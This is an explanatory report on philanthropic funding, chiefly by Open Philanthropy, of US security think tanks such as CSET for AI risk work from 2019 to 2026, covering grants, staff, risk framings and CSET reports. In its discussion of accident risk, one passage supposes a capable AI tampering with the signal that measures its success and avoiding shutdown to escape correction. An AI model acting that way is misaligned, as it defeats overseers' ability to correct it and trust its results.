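# Philanthropic funding of US national security think tanks for work on AI risk, 2019–2026

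## Funders, think tanks and three descriptions of AI risk

Between 2019 and 2026, a few philanthropic funders paid for work on AI risk at think tanks that advise the US government on security. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its funding comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, made grants to the RAND Corporation and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and supported fellowships that place AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. The grants became contentious when critics began to trace federal AI policies, particularly limits on chip exports to China and a 2023 executive order, back to them.

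### What a security think tank does, and who pays

A think tank is a research organization that produces analysis and advice for policymakers. The United States has more than 1,000 of them, according to the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, a January 2025 survey of their finances. Their staff brief officials, testify before Congress, supply questions for hearings and sometimes help draft bills, mostly out of public view. Security think tanks do this work on defense, intelligence and foreign policy.

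The Quincy Institute is a think tank that campaigns against what it regards as an overly militarized foreign policy, but its figures are the best available. Federal agencies paid the 50 prominent think tanks in its database at least $1.49 billion from 2019 to 2023, of which more than $1.4 billion went to RAND. Foreign governments gave over $110 million, led by the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Large defense companies gave over $34.7 million, of which CNAS received $6.6 million, more than any other think tank except the Atlantic Council. These totals are minimums, because Quincy counted the low end of each range that a think tank published and 18 of the 50 named no donors. The pattern continued in 2024. According to the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026), Pentagon contractors gave the top 75 foreign policy think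 tanks $7 million that year, and foreign governments gave them more than $25 million.

Quincy left out foundations and individual donors because it lacked the resources to count them, so its database does not include philanthropic grants for AI work. These grants are large by think tank standards. Open Philanthropy committed $55 million to CSET over five years, more than the total Quincy could trace from defense contractors to all 50 think tanks in about the same period.

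RAND began in 1946 as a project of the Army Air Forces, and it runs four federally funded research and development centers, independent bodies that do research for the government. RAND says that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine what it studies. It refuses money from firms whose main business is supplying the Pentagon, but it seeks gifts, which let it study questions it considers too big, complex or new for its clients. The danger of an AI catastrophe was probably one such question in 2019.

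Foundations paid for security expertise long before AI. In 1973 the Ford Foundation set aside $4.5 million (roughly $26 million in 2019 dollars) for research and teaching on arms control, according to Evangelista (2025), *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States*. Ford's president, McGeorge Bundy, had been President Kennedy's national security adviser and a Harvard dean, and Harvard received the largest share, $3 million, with little of the usual paperwork. Bundy worried that no one would succeed the scientists who had advised on nuclear weapons since World War II. The Harvard center had more than 400 research fellows in its first 25 years. Open Philanthropy's grant to Georgetown is similar in many ways, except that Ford funded several universities at once.

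Most of the foundations lost interest after the Cold War. The Wilson Center notes that Hewlett and MacArthur later stopped funding work on nuclear risk too, for lack of measurable progress on policy. A funder who wanted to build a new security specialty in the late 2010s had little competition.

### Moskovitz, Tuna and the grantmaker they built

Tuna was a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal* before she and Moskovitz set up a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. Karnofsky (2012) reported in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that they intended to give away most of their wealth in their lifetimes. The couple asked GiveWell, a nonprofit co-founded by Holden Karnofsky that looks for charities backed by strong evidence, to help them choose causes. That joint project became Open Philanthropy, which separated from GiveWell in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

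Open Philanthropy employs staff who investigate and recommend grants. Good Ventures has no employees and pays many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. Others are paid through a public charity, an affiliated advocacy fund or donor-advised funds, which are charity accounts whose holders suggest where the money should go. In 2023 Good Ventures paid out $575 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation and about $4 million in grants of its own, according to Good Ventures' *How do we decide what to fund?*.

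Formally, one body advises and another decides, but the same couple are involved in both. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, Tuna chaired the boards of both the company that employed the grantmakers and the nonprofit that employed the researchers, and Moskovitz sat on both. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists them in the same positions under the new name. Other donors have become more important, supplying over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* by Alexander Berger (2026), who has run the organization since 2023. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, put its giving to date at $7 billion, with about $2 billion expected in 2026.

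Three other funders support AI policy work on a smaller scale. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, which a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard established with his family, is a large general foundation with no particular theory of AI. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main concern is the survival of humanity. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on where to give. It is not fully independent of Open Philanthropy, since Coefficient Giving (2025) lists Longview among the advisories it supported with early general funding.

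### Effective altruism and the decision to fund work on AI

Open Philanthropy's interest in AI came out of effective altruism, a movement that philosophers and charity evaluators started around 2010. Berger, in the interview with Smith, described its goal as "using reason and evidence to help others as much as possible". Its followers compare causes that most donors never weigh against each other, such as malaria, the treatment of farm animals and the chance of human extinction. They also give weight to improbable events when the stakes are high enough. Berger conceded that the label now carries "a lot of baggage". Some of that baggage dates from 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors, was charged with fraud.

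Open Philanthropy scores a possible cause by its importance, by how little money others spend on it, and by whether more money would help. It began funding AI work in 2015, and Karnofsky gave the fullest statement of the reasons a year later in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Karnofsky saw at least a 10 percent chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, would arrive within 20 years. If the consequences could include a global catastrophe, Karnofsky argued, even a 10 percent chance made the problem more important than most others a philanthropist might take on, and few people were working on it. Karnofsky had long doubted that more money would help, because useful work might not be possible so far ahead of the technology, but conversations with researchers had shifted that view.

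In the essay, Karnofsky saw a risk that an "echo chamber" of close advisers and effective altruists had distorted the organization's thinking, and sought out sceptics. The staff approached 35 researchers, of whom 25 agreed to talk. Karnofsky also thought that government regulation of AI would probably do harm at that stage. He nevertheless wanted institutions with policy expertise to work out how governments should respond to different AI scenarios, and was open to paying for analysis that argued against intervention "for the foreseeable future". Security think tanks were an obvious place to look for that expertise.

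In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with Stanford PACS, the university's center on philanthropy, Tuna recalled that she had cared most about global health and had not felt her colleagues' urgency about AI until she watched the technology advance. Until then, she trusted their judgment. The early AI grants therefore reflect the convictions of a small staff more than the donor's.

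### Accident, misuse and structure

Karnofsky's essay divided the main dangers into accidents and misuse, and grouped the rest, chiefly the loss of jobs to automation, as risks that Open Philanthropy was less likely to pursue. A year later its program officer for AI, Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, instead distinguished between systems that fail to do what people want and the ways powerful actors might react to AI.

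The version that matters most for the think tanks appeared in February 2019 on Lawfare, a website about national security law. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe 2019) argued that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse left out a third kind of danger. Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student at Yale with a fellowship at Georgetown. He later worked at CSET and co-founded Horizon, which runs the fellowships in Congress and federal agencies. Allan Dafoe directed a center on AI governance at Oxford. Their three descriptions follow.

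- **Accident risk** is harm from a system that behaves in ways its makers or users did not intend. A self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes.
- **Misuse risk** is harm from people who deliberately use AI to do damage. Someone fabricates a realistic video of a politician in order to disrupt an election.
- **Structural risk** is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and relations between actors. Suppose AI lets one nuclear power track another's missile submarines. The second country can no longer count on being able to strike back after an attack, so in a crisis it has a reason to strike early. No machine has malfunctioned and nobody has misused one.

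Each description suggests a different remedy. People worried about accidents want better engineering and testing, while those worried about misuse want to keep dangerous tools from dangerous people. If the risk is structural, replacing one careless engineer or malicious user changes little, because whoever takes their place faces the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore called for shared norms and institutions, citing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as precedents.

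The categories overlap, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated with the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to stop, although early commentary had blamed its vision software. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that jerky stops would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. Most people would classify the crash as an accident, but the cause was largely commercial pressure. Classifying a case therefore partly means choosing which cause to stress, and with it which policy to recommend.

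"Accident" also covers cases ranging from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's car crash to the one that most worried Karnofsky, in which a highly capable system pursues the wrong goal, for example by tampering with the signal that measures its success and then avoiding shutdown so that nobody can correct it. An official who would dismiss Karnofsky's case as science fiction could readily agree that the Pentagon should test its software. A think tank could write about "AI accidents" both for that official and for readers who shared Karnofsky's worry, and the phrase alone would not show which kind of accident the author meant.

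Structural risk was a more familiar idea in Washington. Thomas Schelling, a founder of the modern theory of deterrence, was part of RAND's circle in the early Cold War, and the submarine example adds a new sensor to a Cold War problem.

### The competition framing

Many people in Washington already described AI policy differently, chiefly as a contest with a rival state, usually China. People who use this competition framing typically ask which country has more researchers, better chips or faster adoption by the armed forces, and they emphasize the danger of the United States falling behind.

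The competition and structural descriptions of AI risk both start from the fact that states race each other. In the competition framing, the answer is to move faster, but in the structural description that is a large part of the danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who expected the United States to adopt fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage in speed. If each side reasons this way, both can end up with weapons that neither wanted.

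*Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy's write-up of its CSET grant, objected at the outset that security policymakers were "often overly focused on technological superiority", which does nothing to prevent accidents or arms races and could make both much worse. The staff took this argument from *Technology Roulette*, a report for CNAS by Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary. Open Philanthropy had also helped to fund the report's promotion, so in this case the funder was paying to spread an idea it had taken from a think tank's author.

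The objection did not rule out work on China. The same page praises a founding team that included a former CIA analyst of Chinese science. Some measures also suit both outlooks. A limit on chip exports, for example, appeals to an official who wants to stay ahead of China and to a researcher who wants fewer actors able to build dangerous systems. An author who favors the limit for the researcher's reason has a strong incentive to lead with the official's, because the audience already accepts it.

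### Selection and influence

Agreement between a think tank and its funder can come from selection or from influence. Suppose a foundation that worries about old dams gives an institute $1 million, and a year later the institute publishes a report in favor of federal dam inspections. If the institute's hydrologist had argued for inspections for a decade, and the foundation chose the institute for that reason, the agreement comes from selection. If the institute had wanted to leave dams to the states and changed its position after the money arrived, the agreement comes from influence. The report could be identical in both cases, so to tell them apart one has to know what the institute published before the grant, and whether it ever published anything the foundation disliked.

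A donor's choice of whom to fund can do harm even if nobody changes their mind. With $1 million, the hydrologist can hire three analysts and testify twice a year, while a colleague who thinks levees are the greater danger finds no donor and moves to another job. Congress then hears far more about dams than about levees.

There is good evidence that corporate donors influence the nonprofits they fund, at least when the donors have a product at stake. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2018) compared the public comments that companies and nonprofits sent to federal agencies about draft rules from 2003 to 2016 with grants from corporate foundations. Even after allowing for the likelihood that companies give to groups with similar interests, it found that a recent grant made a nonprofit 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule as the donor company, according to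 Chicago Booth's summary. The two comments also tended to resemble each other. Moskovitz and Tuna's grants did not come from a company defending a product, although the funder's shares in the AI company Anthropic complicate the comparison.

For think tanks the evidence is more qualitative. In *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022), Egeland and Pelopidas surveyed the funding of 45 leading think tanks and interviewed staff and grant managers. Nearly all took money from nuclear weapons contractors or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, and interviewees described censoring themselves to keep it. Such interviews show that the pressure exists, but not how often it changes a conclusion. Outright purchase seems to be rare, but it happens. In 2016 CNAS received $250,000 for a private study of whether the United Arab Emirates should join an agreement that restricts missile and drone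 exports. Its chief executive had sent the proposal to the Emirati ambassador to ask whether it was what he had in mind. The Quincy Institute, which recounts the episode, also acknowledges that donors may seek out people who already agree with them, and that its data do not imply causation.

Writing from the funder's side in a 2016 essay, Karnofsky warned that people whom Open Philanthropy paid to discuss misuse would have an incentive to make the subject as prominent as they could, and might bring on the premature regulation that Karnofsky wanted to avoid. Funding can influence grantees in this way without any instructions from the donor, and even against the donor's wishes.

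## The 2019 grant that created a Georgetown think tank

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*, a podcast interview with one of the founders, Wiblin and Harris (2019) described it as the funder's largest grant to date. Karnofsky counted it as the largest AI recommendation of 2018 in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, it would have been the largest of 2019 had it not been counted in 2018.

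The public learned of the grant on February 28, when Georgetown announced the center. Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, posted a short notice the same day, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019), which linked to a longer page explaining the reasons for the grant. Muehlhauser did not write that page, but he and CSET staff reviewed it. As a result, it may leave out some awkward matters, although it does list four reservations about the grant.

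### The case for the grant

Open Philanthropy expected that if AI research kept up its pace, people would increasingly ask governments to act on it, and governments would respond with large funding decisions or regulation. Those actions could greatly change the benefits and risks of AI, but whether they helped or hurt would depend on details that were hard to foresee in 2019. Open Philanthropy therefore funded advisers, rather than a campaign for any particular law, so that officials would be well informed when they made these decisions.

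It also wanted those advisers to correct the preoccupation with technological superiority that Danzig's report for CNAS had criticized. The same report was the source of the term "emergent effects", which Danzig used for attributes that "are not identifiable in any individual component of a system" but appear in the system as a whole. He gave World War I as an example. Helen Toner, the founder whom Wiblin interviewed, described a version of that example but warned that she had not checked the history. In her account, once one army boarded its trains for the front, its rivals had to start boarding theirs, and the countries then found it very hard to stop.

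Open Philanthropy's examples for AI were arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, the kind of danger that Zwetsloot and Dafoe were calling structural risk at about the same time. It based its argument on accidents and emergent effects, which it placed among the most important risks from advanced AI, and mentioned deliberate misuse only in the background to the grant.

Open Philanthropy considered the grant an "excellent bet" within its "hits-based" approach, which accepts that many grants will achieve little if a few achieve a great deal. In his 2020 essay *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Muehlhauser gave an example of a hit in security policy. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on preventing their spread, which produced a study by Ash Carter, later secretary of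 defense, and others. Carnegie's president arranged for the researchers to present their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter then helped draft the law that the two senators introduced later that year, and by 2013 the resulting program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

The example involved a small group of experts, a good report and direct access to lawmakers, and it shows the kind of return Open Philanthropy hoped for. Muehlhauser did not suggest that AI resembled loose warheads, and he acknowledged that Open Philanthropy might never fund anything as effective.

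### Jason Matheny and the founding team

The case for the grant depended heavily on CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny. He held posts at Princeton and Oxford, the World Bank, the Center for Biosecurity and the Applied Physics Laboratory before joining the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops new technology for US intelligence agencies, according to CSET's *Jason Matheny*. He directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018. He also co-chaired the task force behind the federal AI research plan that the White House released in 2016, according to Georgetown University's *Largest US Center on Artificial Intelligence and Policy Comes to Georgetown*. He sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018.

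That record would have impressed the Pentagon, but Open Philanthropy had further reasons to like him. It believed that he was "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and that he broadly shared its interest in "cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible", which is close to a definition of effective altruism. As evidence it cited his years in global health, his contribution to a World Bank publication on disease control, and New Harvest, a nonprofit he co-founded to support research on cell-grown meat. It thought he combined these qualities with government experience to a unique degree.

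The staff checked his standing with leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking. They treated these conversations as reference checks and kept the names private, so outsiders cannot tell how many people they asked or whether any had doubts.

By its own account, Open Philanthropy selected Matheny, who had strong security credentials and already shared much of its outlook, and paid for an institution under his leadership. If CSET later agreed with its funder about AI accidents, his views before the grant would be enough to explain it. Such agreement therefore cannot show that officials who knew the subject would have reached the same view without the money.

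Toner had an even closer link to the funder. Before becoming the first director of strategy at CSET, Open Philanthropy's largest grantee, she had worked for the funder as a senior research analyst, and her job there included advising grantmakers and officials on AI. Between the two jobs, she spent nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI as an affiliate of the Oxford center that Dafoe directed. Open Philanthropy stated her earlier job on the grant page. She told Wiblin that she had left Open Philanthropy to spend time in China and heard about the Washington job while she was there.

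Of the seven colleagues listed with Matheny, only Toner had a biography that included a job with the funder. Four of the others had held federal posts. Dewey Murdick, who ran the data science team, had worked at the Department of Homeland Security and at IARPA. William Hannas had been the CIA's lead open-source analyst of Chinese science, Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon, and Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces. The other two were Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown scholar of cybersecurity, and Tessa Baker, who ran operations. Matheny also recruited people from the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI. Security officials would recognize his staff as colleagues, which few effective altruist organizations could have offered in 2019.

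### Why a new center, and why a university

Open Philanthropy could have spent the money at existing think tanks. It had already helped to promote Danzig's report for CNAS, and Muehlhauser lists grants to the Wilson Center, which ran AI seminars for congressional staff. On the CSET page, Open Philanthropy called the team "uniquely well-positioned" but did not compare it with any alternative. The fuller explanations of the choice come from the grant's recipients, who naturally favor it.

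In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, published at the launch, Matheny said that policymakers had grown steadily more interested in AI over four years and that think tanks "had trouble keeping up". Toner told Wiblin this was because think tanks and universities had little spare money or time for a new subject, and because very few people knew both machine learning and policy well enough to brief an undersecretary of defense. A grant to an established think tank might have paid for two or three such people. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), Toner recalled that when the founders proposed a whole organization on technology and security, people asked whether they meant four staff.

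Long-term money also gave CSET's researchers more freedom to choose their topics. Murdick, by then the center's director, said in 2021 that they could pursue the most important ones without "being wedded to short-term project deliverables". RAND, by contrast, mostly studies what its clients ask about. CSET used this freedom early on to build a team of data scientists who collected published papers, investment records, job postings and résumés. Toner hypothesized that intelligence agencies had neglected this material because anyone could read it. Such a team would have been hard to build on a series of one-year project grants.

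Georgetown gave CSET advantages that a freestanding nonprofit would have lacked. Toner credited the university with a reputation in Washington for security work, experts in neighboring fields, and connections to decision-makers, and said the dean of its School of Foreign Service was enthusiastic. Matheny cited the school's alumni in government and its location, and CSET took offices next to the Capitol. Georgetown said the founders had chosen it over several other top-25 universities. Its familiar name was probably a further advantage, though nobody mentioned it, because a new independent institute funded almost entirely by one Facebook fortune would have had to explain itself to every official it met.

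Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, offered Toner a different theory in 2025, that CSET existed "only because of Jason Matheny". He thought funders of AI safety work did not take competition with China seriously until someone they trusted persuaded them. Open Philanthropy's 2019 page partly supports this, since it wrote that Matheny's leadership "contributes substantially to our case for this grant". But Karnofsky had wanted institutions with policy expertise as early as 2016, so Schneider's theory explains CSET's attention to China better than it explains the funder's wish for a think tank. Toner had earlier put demand in Washington first, and named Matheny's availability and Georgetown's welcome as the other important factors.

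### Goals that suited the audience

CSET set itself three main goals:

- assess developments in key technologies around the world, particularly in countries that interest US policymakers;
- write reports and give briefings that offer practical policy options;
- prepare staff, students and faculty for important roles in policymaking.

None of these goals mentions accidents, arms races or the limits of technological superiority. The three lines of research Matheny described at the launch have a similar emphasis. One was on measuring how competitive each country's science and industry were. Another covered how trade and workforce policy should work in a global competition, and how to protect information from theft. The last concerned AI's effect on technologies such as cyber weapons, and was the only one in which Matheny asked how rival nations could avoid accidents and miscalculation.

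Matheny did talk about accidents, in terms that security officials could accept. He told Georgetown's interviewer that people should worry less about how powerful AI systems were than about how "brittle and fragile" they were, since a computer science undergraduate could fool most of them. He dismissed comparisons with Skynet, the malevolent machine in the *Terminator* films. This was a fair description of the systems of 2019, but it concerned a much more ordinary risk than Karnofsky's worry about a highly capable system that resists correction.

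The demand that made CSET possible also shaped its agenda. Toner explained that CSET chose many of its topics based on conversations with officials, who were then mostly asking about competition between the United States and China. The staff would decide how to frame each question and exactly which version to answer. A center that works this way takes on some of the preoccupation with competition that its funder wanted to correct. The defense is that officials rarely listen to advice on questions they have not asked, so CSET had to be useful on China before they would listen to it about arms races.

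Open Philanthropy seems to have accepted this. In the 2020 essay, Muehlhauser wrote that the funder supported immediate, tractable work if it might improve the long-run outcome, whether or not the grantee cared about transformative AI. The essay cites CSET as an example of better advice on issues "such as great power technology competition". By 2025 the funder's emphasis had changed. Berger and Oehlsen wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that it was "very important for democracies to maintain their competitive advantage in AI" over authoritarian countries. This is consistent with the 2019 page, which objected to the single-minded pursuit of superiority, not to having a lead. But nothing in the later sentence suggests that the funder had once treated Washington's focus on superiority as a problem for its largest grantee to correct. AI's growing geopolitical importance, which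 Berger and Oehlsen pointed to, is enough to explain the change, although six years of working with security institutions may have contributed.

### What the funder feared

The first of the four reservations was that the grant might be too early. The benefits and risks of advanced AI were "speculative and poorly understood", so even a good team might have nothing useful to tell officials yet. Another was that any new organization would run into problems, many of which nobody could anticipate.

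Open Philanthropy feared that a center on AI and security would draw officials' attention to the subject and lead to premature regulation. Karnofsky had raised the same worry in 2016 about paying people to discuss misuse. Open Philanthropy answered that CSET shared its caution and could communicate carefully. It was relying on the people it had picked, and the grant page lists no other safeguard.

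Muehlhauser's essay explains why this mattered so much to the funder. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, or it might increase it by favoring AI development in countries with lower safety standards. Muehlhauser called this doubt about whether a change would be good or bad "sign uncertainty". As an illustration, the essay imagines a $1 million grant with a 60 percent chance of no effect and a 40 percent chance of 100 units of benefit. On average it yields 40 units, or one for every $25,000. If half of that 40 percent is really a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to zero.

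This reasoning favors paying for advice over paying for a campaign, because better information should help whichever policy turns out to be right. But advice also directs attention. A center that briefs Congress on AI every month makes Congress more likely to act on AI, which weakens the argument given Open Philanthropy's own doubts about regulation. Those doubts later eased. By 2025 Berger and Oehlsen were writing that governments had many policy levers they "can and should use right now" to reduce the worst risks, though they remained skeptical of rules aimed at smaller harms.

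The last reservation concerned Matheny. Open Philanthropy wrote that leadership matters more than usual in a new organization, and that if he left, it "would need to reconsider" its support for CSET and its alignment with the center's plans.

### Matheny's departure and the grant that followed

Matheny left CSET after about two years. On March 8, 2021, CSET announced his move to the White House as the National Security Council's coordinator for technology and national security, according to Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021). He also became deputy director for national security at the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that he then brought Buchanan in from CSET on a temporary placement. Matheny stayed at the White House until June 2022 and later became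 president of RAND.

In January 2021, two months before Matheny left, Open Philanthropy added $8 million in general support, which funds an organization's whole work rather than one project. In August, five months after he left, it added another $38.92 million in general support over three years. The one reason it gave for the August grant was "to augment our original support for CSET", particularly its work on security and AI. Its explanation for the January grant was nearly identical, except that it named Matheny as CSET's leader, while the August one named no leader. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* repeats the August wording.

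Open Philanthropy may well have reconsidered its support, as it had said it would need to, and been satisfied. Murdick, the new director, was on the founding team that Open Philanthropy had praised on its 2019 page. The launch grant still had more than two years to run, so Open Philanthropy could have put off a decision that summer if it had serious doubts. But its public explanation does not mention the departure or any review. Anyone who took the 2019 reservation seriously would want to know how Open Philanthropy had resolved it, and a sentence or two would have been enough.

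CSET was more forthcoming in its August 2021 announcement, which called the new money a "vote of confidence" in the center's work and its "policy outcomes". It listed more than 50 full-time staff, more than 120 reports, and former colleagues at the National Security Council, at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and in Congress. *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, an article in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, quotes Murdick as saying that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and that the new one was "a huge tangible validation". Murdick and CSET had an interest in describing it that way, but the explanation is plausible.

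The director's departure, which prompted the funder's reservation, can also be seen as a success. One of the grant's stated goals was to prepare people for key roles in policymaking, and two years later CSET's director was coordinating technology policy at the National Security Council.

### How much CSET received

Published totals for Open Philanthropy's support of CSET differ by several million dollars. The grant records explain most of the difference.

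| Award | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Five years | Launch of CSET |
| January 2021 | $8,000,000 | Not stated | General support |
| August 2021 | $38,920,000 | Three years | General support |
| August 2021 | $3,330,000 | Three years | Research on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses |
| **Total** | **$105,250,000** | | |

Open Philanthropy's three grants to CSET under its AI program total $101.92 million. Other accounts give $97 million, which is the $55 million launch grant plus the $42 million increase that CSET announced in August 2021. No single grant was for $42 million. The most likely explanation is that CSET added the $38.92 million grant to a $3.33 million grant for a study of dual-use biology, which Open Philanthropy recorded under its biosecurity program, for a total of $42.25 million.

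The $97 million figure therefore includes the biology project but leaves out the $8 million from January 2021. The January grant is easy to miss because the same article in The Hoya called the August money CSET's third round of funding and quoted Murdick calling it the second. CSET's total of "more than $100 million from 2019 to 2025" fits the full $105.25 million, or about $15 million a year.

Other donors gave far less. In November 2019 the Hewlett Foundation awarded $2 million over two years for CyberAI, a CSET program on how AI affects cybersecurity. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University For The CyberAI Program* lists four topics: an introduction to the field, AI for attack, AI for defense, and "the idea of accident risk in cyber operations". Accident risk was more explicit in Hewlett's grant than in the goals CSET had set under Open Philanthropy's. Hewlett was not promoting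 a particular theory of AI, so the topic probably came from CSET's staff. This is modest evidence that they cared about accidents for their own reasons.

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation later gave CyberAI $500,000, according to CSET, and a network of universities that promotes public interest technology also contributed. Open Philanthropy's grants were about 42 times as large as Hewlett's and McGovern's combined. CSET could have survived losing Hewlett's or McGovern's funding, but probably not Open Philanthropy's.

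## What the Georgetown center published

Open Philanthropy created CSET so that officials would worry more about AI accidents and arms races and focus less single-mindedly on technological superiority. CSET's reports have dealt with subjects from visas to disease surveillance. Those described below cover its main subjects except chips, but they are not a representative sample, so they don't show how CSET divided its effort.

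### Foreign talent

One of CSET's first reports, *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector*, examined whether American immigration rules were depriving the country of AI specialists. According to CSET's press release, *Restrictive Immigration Policies Threaten U.S. AI Sector*, the report found that foreign-born workers filled a gap in AI talent that would probably persist and might grow. The report proposed reforms to keep the United States competitive.

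*Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, published later in 2019, measured how many international students stayed after earning AI doctorates at American universities. About 90 percent stayed in the short term and more than 80 percent stayed for at least five years, according to CSET's *Despite recent obstacles, majority of international AI PhDs want to work*. According to the report's summary, CSET had found no recent decline in these rates, contrary to popular perception. The researchers still worried that immigration was becoming harder and that other countries were investing in their own AI industries. They recommended easing the rules for highly skilled immigrants while addressing legitimate security concerns. For *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020) surveyed recent graduates of leading programs about where they wanted to live and what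 motivated their careers.

Remco Zwetsloot worked on both the retention study and the survey. In February 2019 he and Dafoe had argued on Lawfare that rivalry between states could itself be dangerous. By the end of the year he was warning that without changes to immigration policy the United States would lose "a vital asset in the international competition for AI leadership". The two positions are compatible, since a country can keep its graduates without rushing unsafe systems into use, but his argument to officials relied on the rivalry without questioning it.

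### Chinese documents and military purchasing

CSET employs people who read Chinese and people who can handle large datasets, which suits it to studying Chinese government records. One of its data briefs compared what the Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, were buying, according to Helen Toner's CSET staff profile. The brief used procurement notices that the two militaries published between April and November 2020.

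*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (September 2025) examined nearly 3,000 contract awards to identify which organizations sell AI to the PLA. The suppliers included newer vendors as well as traditional state-owned contractors. Its researchers concluded in *Foreign Policy* that military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of drawing civilian industry into defense work, had become a reality and that American policy had to adapt. The *Wall Street Journal* covered the report as an exclusive, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, spoke at CSET's conference on it. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) credits the report with informing congressional oversight of chip exports. In 2026, CSET began a second series, on what the PLA was trying to buy.

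William Hannas, the former CIA analyst on the founding team, now works in a group called Peer Watch. The group argues that China is aggressively pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, by several routes, while American companies concentrate on generative AI. CSET documented such an initiative in Wuhan in one of its spring 2025 reports.

Research like this can feed the race that Open Philanthropy feared, because states often speed up when they believe a rival is ahead, but it can also calm people down. In 2025 the CSET analyst Hanna Dohmen told CNBC that China "still lags significantly" in making semiconductors, and a CSET tool that maps the chip supply chain shows where the United States has a sizable lead. Accurate estimates are useful to people worried about arms races if the reassuring ones get as much attention as the alarming ones.

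### Disinformation written by machines

In May 2021 Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, which examined the question "can automation generate content for disinformation campaigns?" (quoted in Route Fifty, *Report Highlights How AI Could Amplify Future Disinformation Campaigns*, 2021). They tested OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on six tasks, such as producing many short messages on one theme and rewriting a news story to push a different conclusion.

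The report used as its benchmark the Internet Research Agency, which ran a Russian disinformation campaign during the 2016 US election. It found that no existing system could replace the whole agency, but that GPT-3 worked well with experienced human operators, according to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021). In one survey experiment, the share of respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by people. Because readers could not easily recognize the machine's text, the report recommended targeting the fake accounts that spread such messages rather than trying to identify who or what wrote them.

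This study was one of the few CSET studies in this group that tested an AI system directly, and it reached military readers quickly. Breaking Defense (2021), a defense industry news site, quoted the researchers' description of GPT-3 as "autocomplete on steroids".

CSET continued the work with OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse. In October 2021 they brought together 30 experts on AI, influence operations and policy. The resulting report, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), sorted possible countermeasures into four stages: building a model, controlling access to it, the spread of its output, and the formation of readers' beliefs. It described its task as "inherently speculative".

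### Accidents

CSET's fullest treatment of accident risk was *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, July 2021), which examined how AI systems could fail unexpectedly and what the US government could do about it. Its evidence was a dozen invented scenarios, most based on real incidents, rather than a dataset. Arnold and Toner grouped the scenarios using a framework from the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

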